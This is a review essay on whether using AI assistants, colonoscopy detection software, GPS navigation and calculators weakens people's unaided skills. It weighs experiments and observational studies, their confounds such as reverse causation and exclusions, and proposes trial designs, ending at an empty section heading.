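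An outage removes the assistant from everyone at once, at a time that neither the researchers nor the users chose. Researchers can compare users' behaviour during the outage with their behaviour in the same hours of previous weeks, and with that of users of a similar service that kept working. Carry-over is unavoidable because users are used to having help. A fall in their performance shows how they cope with suddenly losing the assistant, not how they would have worked if they had never had it. Some will switch to another assistant or ask a colleague who uses one. Others will postpone difficult work until the service returns, which could make unaided performance look better than it is.

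## Removing the assistant: tests of unaided performance

An outage takes an assistant away by accident, but researchers can also take it away on purpose and test what people can do alone. In the full version of this design, they test everyone unaided, give a randomly chosen half the assistant for a while, then remove it and test everyone again:

effect on unaided performance = change in score for people who had the assistant − change in score for people who never had it

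The test needs a comparison group that never had the assistant, because people improve with practice and tire over time. Suppose people with an assistant score 60 before and 62 after, while people without one score 60 and 70. The effect is −8 points, even though neither group got worse. The group with the assistant missed some practice, which matters to a pupil learning fractions but is different from losing a skill.

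This design can't measure how people treated the advice while they had it, because they take the final test without it. Someone may copy answers for ten minutes without thinking and still know how to add fractions. A low score after removal is also ambiguous, since people who can still do a task may not try as hard.

### Fractions and reading after a short session with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 US adults. In the first, 354 people attempted 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen 191 of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar disappeared for the last three. The instructions had said that ChatGPT would sometimes be unavailable,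 but not when. Pay did not depend on right answers, and anyone could skip a problem. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of lower persistence.

People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the AI could solve three by copying its answers. The exclusions therefore removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone, but only six of the 191 with AI. If all the excluded people had solved none of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but plausible for people who had struggled with nearly all the earlier problems.

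The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and excluding people who solved none of them. This time the researchers excluded similar shares of the two groups (11.7% with AI and 12.9% without). After the AI was removed, people who had used it solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for the others, or about one fewer solved problem for every five or six people. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the other group skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

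The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. Of the 201 people recruited, 168 remained after exclusions. Those who had used the AI for five questions got 76% of the next three right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%. Skips included any answer given in under five seconds, which was too fast for anyone to have read the text.

### What the drop consists of

"Deskilling" is the wrong word for these results, because adults are unlikely to forget how fractions work in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

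Skipped problems account for some of the gap. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted and the others solved 83%, which narrows the gap from six percentage points to four. But people can also attempt a problem half-heartedly, so the remaining four points may reflect differences in effort as well as ability.

Practice probably explains some of the difference between the groups too. People without the AI had just worked through 11 similar problems by hand, and one of those problems reappeared unchanged in the final test. Both groups had seen that problem, but people with the AI may never have solved it themselves.

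A third possibility is that people resented losing the help. Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, working unaided feels harder by comparison. They tried to equalise the disruption by giving the other group a sidebar of worked examples and removing it at the same point. But those examples only repeated solutions people had already seen, so losing them was a much smaller loss than losing a tool that supplies every answer. The experiment also had only three test problems, so it can't show whether any resentment wears off over a longer test.

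The drop was concentrated among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers:

| How people used the AI (second experiment) | Number of people | Solved after removal | Skipped after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly for answers** | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| **For hints or clarification** | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| **Not at all** | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| **Never had it** | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but the bottom two rows show that groups with similar starting scores can still differ. People who ignored the AI and people who never had it both worked unaided throughout and started at nearly the same level, yet those who ignored it scored 12 points higher at the end. The most likely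 explanation is that people who turn down answers are more able or more determined in ways that three easy problems did not reveal. People who ask for hints could differ from people who ask for answers in the same way.

### School mathematics, with and without safeguards

Researchers have to assign the kind of help at random to find out whether it matters. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised set problems, and then everyone took a closed-book exam on closely matching problems. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes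 and told to give hints instead of answers.

| | Practice score | Exam score, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| **Notes and textbooks** | 28% | 32% |
| **GPT Base** | 42% | 27% |
| **GPT Tutor** | 65% | 32% |

The figure for each AI group is the average for classes without AI plus the estimated effect. GPT Base lowered exam scores by 5.4 points, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor left them almost unchanged, even though it more than doubled practice scores. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to exam performance. The pupils also misjudged the tools' effects. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

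The exam counted towards pupils' grades, so lower effort is a less convincing explanation here than in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Missed learning is more likely, since the pupils were still consolidating the topics.

The two tools differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the message pupils sent most often. Its mistakes could have taught pupils wrong methods, but pupils with GPT Base did not do clearly worse in the exam on problems where it tended to make logical errors, and the evidence on arithmetic errors was weak. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main problem was pupils' use of the tool as a "crutch". Current models make far fewer such mistakes, so they are less likely to mislead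 pupils, but this also makes copying more rewarding.

Other experiments have found that AI help improves learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam with money at stake. Access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own, which counts against the idea that people should always think before they get help. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found marginal gains on delayed tests when AI help was part of a practice program that required students to master each type of problem.

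In all these studies, people had to ask for help or at least decide what to do with a chat window. Colonoscopy offers a way to test advice that people get without asking for it.

### Colonoscopy: a fall in detection on days without the software

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, whether or not the doctor has already noticed it. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

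Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some dates and not on others, at random. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 1,443 examinations were performed by 19 doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

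This study measured how doctors worked on days without software that they were getting used to and still had on other days. Many accounts instead treat it as a study of what happens when doctors lose the software. Budzyń and colleagues blurred this distinction themselves in a published reply to letters, where they described a fall "once AI was withdrawn".

More seriously, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, with and without software, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload could have lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for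 patients' sex and whether they were 60 or older, and the fall remained. But they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients, and they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

With the software switched on, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, slightly more than on days without it but less than the 28.4% before it was introduced. Randomised trials suggest that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points, so the aided rate should have been well above 28.4% if nothing else had changed. Budzyń and colleagues infer that regular exposure had weakened doctors' unaided detection, and that it may have done so in the comparison groups of earlier trials too, making the software look better than it is. However, a new mix of patients with fewer adenomas would also lower the rate both with and without the software,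 and the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), so any additional growths they missed were mostly less advanced.

### Colonoscopy: no clear change after removal

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' performance before they used AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies across these phases, which followed that fixed order. Seven were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

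| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues report neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

The lack of a significant change does not rule out a decline. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the assistant was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Given a detection rate of 28.3% before removal, that interval corresponds to a rate between about 23% and 31% afterward, so a fall of five points would still fit the data. The corresponding odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The two intervals overlap, and the estimates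 differ by about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the studies' results may differ less than their conclusions suggest.

The inexperienced doctors' result is harder to interpret because the study had no group that never had the software. Their final phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and trainees normally improve over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. The median patient was also five years older in the last phase than in the first, and 15% of patients had inflammatory bowel disease, down from 26%. Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with the disease, so both changes would have raised detection. The reported comparison between the two phases doesn't adjust for either. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed.

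For the experienced doctors, a simpler explanation is that they had hardly relied on the software, so removing it would have had little effect on their performance. Their detection rate did not rise when they had it, and some doctors in the study found its sound alerts disturbing.

### Three years without a decline in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half its examination rooms had the detection software, so doctors worked both with and without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined using the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection did not decline in the rooms without the software. In those rooms, doctors who started with high detection rates improved,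 and the others showed no significant change.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors** | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced | 53, no novices |
| **Software during the later unaided examinations** | Still in use on other days | Removed | Still in use in other rooms |
| **What counted as a detection** | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more, measured by eye | An adenoma |
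| **Time covered** | 6 months | About 3½ years | 3 years |
| **Unaided detection after exposure** | Fell by 6 points | No significant change | No decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software, and that the effect disappears once the software is gone. The Japanese result is a problem for this explanation, because those doctors were still using the software too. The effect could fade as doctors learn to work both with and without the software, or three years of extra experience could have masked the effect.

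The studies' different definitions of a detection might explain more. If doctors who are used to the software mainly overlook tiny adenomas, this would show up in the Polish measure but not the Norwegian one. That would fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland. But it can't explain the Japanese result, because that study also counted small adenomas.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese study found about twice as many invasive cancers without the software as with it. They suggest that the software's boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. If so, the adenoma detection rate could hold steady while detection of serious growths declined. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura answers that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that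 the cancers averaged 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference. Okumura thinks undetected differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. That is a fair answer, but it also weakens the study's main finding, which depends on the same matching of patients.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the study reassuring but notes that it covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. The editorial also describes the Polish result as a decline after withdrawal, "especially among less experienced endoscopists". But the software stayed in use, and every doctor in the Polish study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Sánchez's review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats the Polish fall as an early signal that does not establish a lasting loss of skill, which seems about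 right. However, the review found no other direct evidence on the question, although the Norwegian and Japanese studies had appeared before its searches.

### Telling lost skill from other causes

A fall in unaided performance has at least four possible causes, and each predicts something different:

| Cause | What researchers should see | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost skill** | People still do worse when they try hard and have plenty of time, and recover only with practice | Repeat the test for months after removal |
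| **Lower effort** | People spend less time or search less thoroughly, and recover quickly when accuracy matters to them | Pay a random half for correct answers, and record effort |
| **Surprise at removal** | Performance dips on the first few tasks, then returns | Warn a random half in advance, and use more than three tasks |
| **Changed cases** | Performance falls on everyday work but not on a fixed set of cases | Give everyone the same cases before and after |

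In colonoscopy, lower effort may come more from habit than from low motivation. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed how they worked. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when detection software was running. A doctor who has learned to wait for the software to draw a box around a polyp may keep scanning less widely when it is off, even if they could still find the polyp by looking in the right place.

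van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call this kind of change "skill reallocation". Doctors may spend less attention on spotting polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging what they find. The letter argues that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. That is plausible for doctors who always have the software. It is little comfort to a patient examined on a day without it, unless the reallocated attention improves something else.

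A randomised removal trial could largely settle whether doctors do worse without the software because they have lost skill or because they are in the habit of expecting help. Researchers would randomly assign doctors who already use the software to keep it every day, have it on alternate days, or lose it completely. If doctors on alternate days did worse without the software than doctors who had lost it completely, the cause would be the habit of expecting help, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect. If both groups did equally badly and did not improve, lost skill would be more likely. A fourth group of doctors who had never used the software would show how detection changes over the same period without it, but researchers could assign people to this group only at centres that had not yet adopted the software.

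Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the software in random order. These trials need fewer people, but they are better for measuring short-lived effects than deskilling. The same is true of switching an assistant on and off for whole teams.

The trial would also have to be much larger than existing studies. Pedersen and colleagues studied six experienced doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, researchers would need about 3,400 unaided examinations per group, or 34 doctors doing 100 each. The required number would be higher in practice, because examinations by the same doctor resemble one another.

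Patients will differ between periods even in a large trial, so all the doctors could also watch the same recorded examinations at the start, a week after the assistant is removed, and again after three months and a year. Recordings don't test how well doctors steer the camera, but the number of polyps in them would be known. Eye tracking would help to show why doctors miss polyps. If they looked directly at a polyp for as long as before and still failed to report it, their ability to recognise polyps would have weakened. If they never looked at that part of the screen, the problem would be how they search, and a reminder might be enough to correct it.

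## Satellite navigation and calculators: does long use weaken the skill?

AI assistants are too new for anyone to know what decades of use do to people's unaided ability. Pocket calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, and satellite navigation has been common in cars since the 2000s, so researchers have had much longer to look for lasting effects. Both tools do tasks that people used to practise often. But most of the research compares people who chose to use a tool a lot with people who chose to use it less, so it is hard to establish that the tool weakened anyone's skill.

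### Mental maps and learned turns

People navigate without help in two main ways. One is to build a mental map by learning where landmarks are in relation to each other. Someone who knows that the station is north of the river and the library is east of the station can work out a new route when a street is closed. The other is to learn a sequence of turns, such as left at the bakery and right at the church. This takes less attention and works well on a daily commute, but it doesn't help when someone has to leave the usual route.

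The two methods rely on different parts of the brain. Mental maps depend on the hippocampus, which is also important for remembering events, and learned turns depend on the caudate nucleus, which is involved in habits. Following a navigation app is more like using learned turns, because the driver responds to each instruction with a turn. Regular users might therefore get less practice at building mental maps.

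*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested this idea with two virtual mazes. (Researchers generally use "GPS" to mean any navigation app or device.) In the first maze, 12 paths lead out from a central platform, with landmarks such as pyramids and a pond in the distance. Participants see two neighbouring paths at a time and learn which one leads to a hidden object. They might learn that the object is slightly to the right of the pyramids, or they might learn to go left when they see the pyramids. The test then pairs the correct path with its neighbour on the other side, so the correct path is now on the right. People who learned the object's position still find it, but those who learned "go left" take the wrong path.

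In the second maze, participants collect objects from four of eight paths, then find the remaining objects in the other four. Once they can do this without mistakes, a wall is raised to hide the landmarks. This time, people who relied on landmarks make more errors. Participants also draw a map of the maze and explain how they solved it. Because a mental map helps in one maze and is a handicap in the other, using both tests can distinguish a change of method from a general lack of ability or effort.

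### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot's 50 participants had an average age of 28 and drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Interviewers estimated their lifetime hours of GPS use by asking how much they used it in a typical week and how this had changed over the years. About three years later, 13 of them came back and took the tests again. The table gives some of the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1:

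| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 people) | GPS hours since the first visit and change in score (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct choices, first test with new pairs** | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| **Correct choices, second test with new pairs** | −0.08 | −0.68 |
| **Quality of the drawn map** | −0.22 | −0.52 |
| **Landmarks noticed** | −0.26 | −0.57 |
| **Errors once the landmarks were hidden** | 0.04 | 0.02 |

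People who had used GPS more tended to draw worse maps and notice fewer landmarks, but the links were weak. A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS use accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. Dahmani and Bohbot count most of the correlations in the first column as significant, using one-sided intervals because they had predicted the direction of the effect. A conventional two-sided test with 50 people would require a correlation of about 0.28 in either direction, and none of these is that large. If heavy users had switched from mental maps to learned turns, they should have made fewer errors when the landmarks disappeared, but the last row shows no sign of this.

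The follow-up correlations are larger but much less certain. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned a second visit, and many of the participants, who were mostly students, had moved away or could not be reached, so the follow-up included only 13 people. In a group that small, after adjusting for starting levels, a correlation must be about 0.60 to be statistically significant in a two-sided test. Four of the 22 follow-up correlations pass that threshold, where about one would be expected by chance. This is suggestive, but several of the measures overlap, and one or two unusual people in such a small group can create a strong correlation or hide one. Dahmani and Bohbot advise against strong conclusions.

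### Which came first, the GPS or the poor sense of direction?

Even a strong correlation between GPS use and poor navigation would not show that GPS weakens the skill, because people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. Researchers call it reverse causation when the supposed effect is really the cause. Suppose that GPS has no effect on anyone's ability, and that 70% of 50 poor navigators use it daily, compared with 40% of 50 good ones. Then 35 of the 55 daily users (64%) would be poor navigators, compared with 15 of the other 45 people (33%). A survey would find that daily users were much worse at navigating, even though GPS had not affected their ability.

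Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by asking people to rate their own sense of direction. The ratings had almost no correlation with lifetime GPS hours (0.07), so they concluded that people had not used GPS to make up for poor navigation. This conclusion holds only if the ratings reflect ability, and in this study they did not. The ratings had no clear link with performance in the second maze, and in the first maze people who rated themselves more highly did slightly worse on the tests with new pairs. People could therefore have used GPS more because they had trouble finding their way, without rating their sense of direction as poor.

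In the follow-up, Dahmani and Bohbot also checked whether people who used GPS more had lost confidence in their sense of direction. They found no significant link, but the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the data can't rule out a strong link in either direction.

Larger samples suggest that people with a poor sense of direction do use GPS more. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, asked 249 students how often they used four functions of a navigation app in places of varying familiarity. On a scale from 0 (never) to 2 (often or always), students whose self-rated sense of direction was below the median averaged 0.95 for turn-by-turn directions, compared with 0.64 for the rest. Both groups reported using directions less in more familiar places. Students used the app most for time and traffic estimates, which a mental map cannot provide.

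Topete and colleagues conclude that people often use GPS to add to what they know about a place, not to replace it. If so, heavy use is partly a sensible response to weak navigation, which fits reverse causation. However, the evidence is people's own accounts, which don't rule out that GPS use also weakens navigation. Someone who lacks confidence may rely on GPS, get less practice and become even less confident.

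Sixty-one of the participants also learned the layout of a virtual campus and then pointed to its buildings from memory. People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (a correlation of −0.34), but the link with how often they used turn-by-turn directions was weaker and could have been due to chance (−0.23). This difference matters because feeling dependent is partly an opinion about one's own ability. Dahmani and Bohbot's dependence scale, for example, asks people whether they get lost easily in new places without GPS, and a poor navigator would agree even if GPS had done them no harm.

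The largest of these studies, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), found no clear link between GPS use and navigation. More than 800 US adults played a mobile game in which they studied a map, then steered a boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. People who relied on GPS more did not take longer routes overall. The questionnaire was nearly the same as one that Dahmani and Bohbot used, so the different result probably comes from the sample size or the type of task. Reading and remembering a map is a different skill from learning a place by moving through it, and people who use navigation apps may still get some practice reading maps.

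Later papers can overlook the possibility of reverse causation when they cite a finding. Topete and colleagues state that their data cannot show whether GPS use affects navigation ability or ability affects GPS use. Ying, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge through repeated mobile map-assisted navigation episodes*, nevertheless cite their work as evidence that reliance on turn-by-turn apps leads to "long-term deterioration in navigation ability".

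### Experiments with and without GPS

Researchers can avoid reverse causation by deciding who uses GPS. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies, including 11 experiments that compared GPS with a paper map, a compass, directions from other people or no aid. In a meta-analysis of 18 of the 23 studies, more GPS use went with less knowledge of the surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and a worse self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). For wayfinding (reaching a destination efficiently), the correlation was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.41.

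These averages mix experiments with surveys, and the two kinds of study disagree. Counting the studies in the review by type gives:

| | Worse with GPS | No difference | Better with GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the surroundings, experiments** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Knowledge of the surroundings, other studies** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wayfinding, experiments** | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| **Wayfinding, other studies** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

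The only consistent evidence of harm to people's knowledge of their surroundings comes from studies that did not assign GPS use, so reverse causation is possible. One of those five studies also provides weaker evidence than its inclusion in the count suggests. In *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) showed 108 students a building in a street scene and asked them to find it on a rotated map. Students who felt more dependent on GPS were just as fast and accurate as the others. The only difference was that they moved their eyes between more points, and this link was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Yan and colleagues interpret the extra eye movements as a sign of impaired spatial cognition, but students who are equally fast and accurate may just be searching differently.

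Miola and colleagues rated seven of the 23 studies as having a low risk of bias, 11 a moderate risk and five a high risk. Four of the five high-risk studies were experiments, and only seven of the 11 experiments reported assigning people to conditions at random.

The comparison group can also have an advantage. In a 2008 experiment by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, people walked six routes with GPS, with a paper map, or unaided after an experimenter had led them along each route. The GPS group was worse than the unaided group at pointing back to the start and drawing the route. But the unaided group had walked every route twice, so the extra exposure may explain part of the gap.

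Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments measured how well people did while using GPS. The mostly good results in that row therefore don't show how well people would do without it, just as pupils' practice scores with a chatbot were a poor guide to their exam results.

Even a flawless experiment of this kind would test what people learn about one place on one trip, not whether they can still learn a new place without help. A visitor who follows an app through Lisbon may remember little of the city and still be as good as ever at learning the next one without an app. Missing out on that knowledge is a real loss, but the visitor would be deskilled only if they had become worse at learning cities in general.

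People can also learn a place while a phone guides them. Ying and colleagues had 45 people walk a route of about 700 metres in Zurich three times in a week, using a digital map that showed the route and their position. People remembered the correct action at 54% of the landmarks after the first walk and 67% after the third, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Their average error in pointing to landmarks fell from 51 to 39 degrees. However, unlike most people on an ordinary trip, they knew a test was coming and had to walk back without the map each time, which gave them a reason to pay attention and some unaided practice.

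### Three months with navigation glasses

To find out whether GPS weakens navigation skill, researchers would have to assign people to use it for months and then test them somewhere new. *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues, 2018) came closest to this design. For three months, 17 people used glasses that displayed GPS directions while they walked or cycled, and 16 others found their way on foot without GPS. Before and after the three months, both groups learned their way around a virtual city and took tests with and without a map on the screen.

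The glasses had no detectable effect on how efficiently people found their way, or on how well they pointed to places without a map. People who had used the glasses did become better at pointing when the map was on the screen. Whether a study found a benefit in pointing would therefore depend on whether it tested people with the map.

This is weak evidence that GPS is harmless. The groups were so small that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about one standard deviation or larger. Assignment was also not random, because the researchers considered how willing people were to wear the device and put those who already wore glasses in the control group. Participants also used the device little. The navigation app ran for an average of 33 hours per person, but the researchers could confirm from the logs only about 15 hours in which people were moving on foot or by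 bicycle with the glasses on and a GPS signal.

Fajnerová and colleagues also scanned participants' brains and found that links between the hippocampus and some other regions had weakened in the GPS group and strengthened in the control group. None of these changes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of connections tested. Navigation had not measurably changed, so it is unclear what the changes would mean for everyday life.

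### Logging what people really use

Most GPS studies rely on people's estimates of their own use, sometimes over a whole lifetime. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, instead recorded how long 217 Android users in Canada and Australia had Google Maps open each day for two weeks. Participants also estimated this time each evening. Their estimates were close to the logs, averaging 16.4 minutes a day compared with the recorded 13.2, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.79.

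This is reassuring about daily estimates, but it may overstate how accurately people estimate. After giving each estimate, participants saw the recorded time for that day and the day before, so they could learn to guess better. People estimating ten years of driving from memory get no such feedback.

Neither logged nor estimated time in the app was significantly linked to participants' self-rated sense of direction. This seems to conflict with Topete and colleagues' results, but total minutes don't distinguish someone who follows every instruction from someone who checks the traffic and then drives a familiar road. People who travelled further also used the app more, whatever their sense of direction. A useful log would record which function people used, whether they knew the area, and whether they looked at the route before or after choosing their own.

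Researchers could also use a log of this kind to check whether the tool replaces practice or creates more of it. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) compared older drivers who were poor at wayfinding. The 161 who used GPS had a typical mileage about 28% higher than the 44 who did not. If GPS gives hesitant drivers the confidence to go out, they may see more places and get more practice. But reverse causation is possible here too, since people who drive more have more reason to use GPS.

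### Calculators in the classroom

Research on calculators has an advantage over most research on GPS because teachers can give calculators to some classes and not others. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 research reports on school pupils in a 1986 meta-analysis, and Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003. Both analyses separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not.

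When pupils had calculators in the test, the results clearly favoured those who used them, but testing for deskilling requires taking the calculators away. In tests without them, Hembree and Dessart found that average pupils who had used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became somewhat better at paper-and-pencil arithmetic and problem solving than those who had not. The exception was the fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Ellington's results for tests without calculators were mixed, but she found no case in which calculators had hindered the development of mathematical skills.

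These pupils used calculators alongside ordinary teaching, so they still learned and practised written methods, and the calculator added to that practice more than replacing it. The harm in fourth grade may have arisen because children that age are still mastering written arithmetic and lose more when they skip it. It could also be a chance result, since Hembree and Dessart examined many grades and Ellington did not find the same harm.

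Both meta-analyses cover schoolchildren, so they don't show what happens to adults who have used a calculator for 20 years. Ellington called for more research on whether pupils keep their skills after the teaching ends. The classes with and without calculators are also less distinct than they look, because pupils who had no calculator at school may well have used one at home.

### Working out the answer first

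The effect of calculator use on learning can depend on how much a person already knows. In a 2008 classroom experiment, Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had third-graders spend a lesson either working out multiplication problems themselves or reading the answers from a calculator. On a later test, children who had known little multiplication beforehand did better if they had worked out the answers. This advantage was smaller for children who had known more. The calculator therefore mainly disadvantaged the weaker pupils, which an average over the whole class would not have shown.

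A 2011 experiment by Aryn Pyke and Jo-Anne LeFevre separated trying to remember an answer from computing it, both of which people do when they work without a calculator. Adults practised made-up sums that combined letters and numbers, such as F + 9, so nobody could know the answers in advance. Some used a calculator straight away, while others first tried to recall the answer. Pyke and LeFevre concluded that using a calculator need not weaken people's memory for answers if they try to recall them first.

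This is similar to asking people for a first answer before they see advice, but here the benefit is to memory rather than to the decision. It also suggests that long-term studies could record whether people use a calculator to check an answer or to avoid finding one. A count of key presses would miss this difference between two people who use a calculator equally often.

### When the calculator is wrong

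In *When Calculators Lie* (2019), Mark LaCour, Norma Cantú and Tyler Davis programmed an on-screen calculator to show wrong answers to some problems, then recorded whether college students said they were suspicious, repeated the calculation or gave a different answer. Many students accepted wrong answers, but those with better number skills were more likely to react. This fits the finding that people with stronger reasoning skills followed a faulty chatbot less often.

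Noticing a wrong answer takes a different skill from the one the calculator replaces. A shopper who multiplies 19 by 21 on a calculator and sees 3,990 can spot the mistake by knowing that 20 times 20 is 400, without doing long multiplication. Adults could forget how to do long division and lose almost nothing, as long as they could still estimate. A general arithmetic test might therefore record a harmless decline, or miss a serious one if it had no estimation questions.

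A driver who uses satellite navigation may no longer remember the way to a cousin's house but still notice when the app directs them north to a town in the south. Researchers should test the skills people would need if the tool failed or gave a wrong answer.

### A trial of long use

A trial of GPS could avoid most of the weaknesses in the existing studies. Researchers would recruit regular users and randomly assign half to a version of their usual app that shows a map and their position but gives no turn-by-turn directions. People are more likely to accept this for six months than to give up navigation apps. If participants agreed, the app would log every trip, including those on which they switched to another product.

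Before and after the six months, everyone would learn the layout of an unfamiliar area on foot, once with their usual app and once with no aid. They would then point to landmarks, take a shortcut and explain what they would do if a street were closed. About 250 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. To see whether any loss lasted, researchers would then give both groups the same app and repeat the unaided test some months later.

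The trial would measure whether regular users regain skill when GPS directions are taken away, which may not match how much skill people lose when they start using them. An adult who learned to navigate with paper maps might recover quickly, while someone who has used GPS since their first driving lesson may have little skill to recover. Researchers could examine this by recruiting learner drivers as a separate group.

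When researchers cannot randomly assign people to use GPS, they can test people's navigation every year and log their GPS use in between. This can help show whether GPS use weakens navigation or weak navigation leads people to use GPS. If poor scores predict heavier use the next year, but heavy use does not predict a later fall in scores, weak navigation is probably causing the use. If heavy use comes before a fall in scores, deskilling is more plausible, though a third factor such as a new job or illness could still affect both.

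### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

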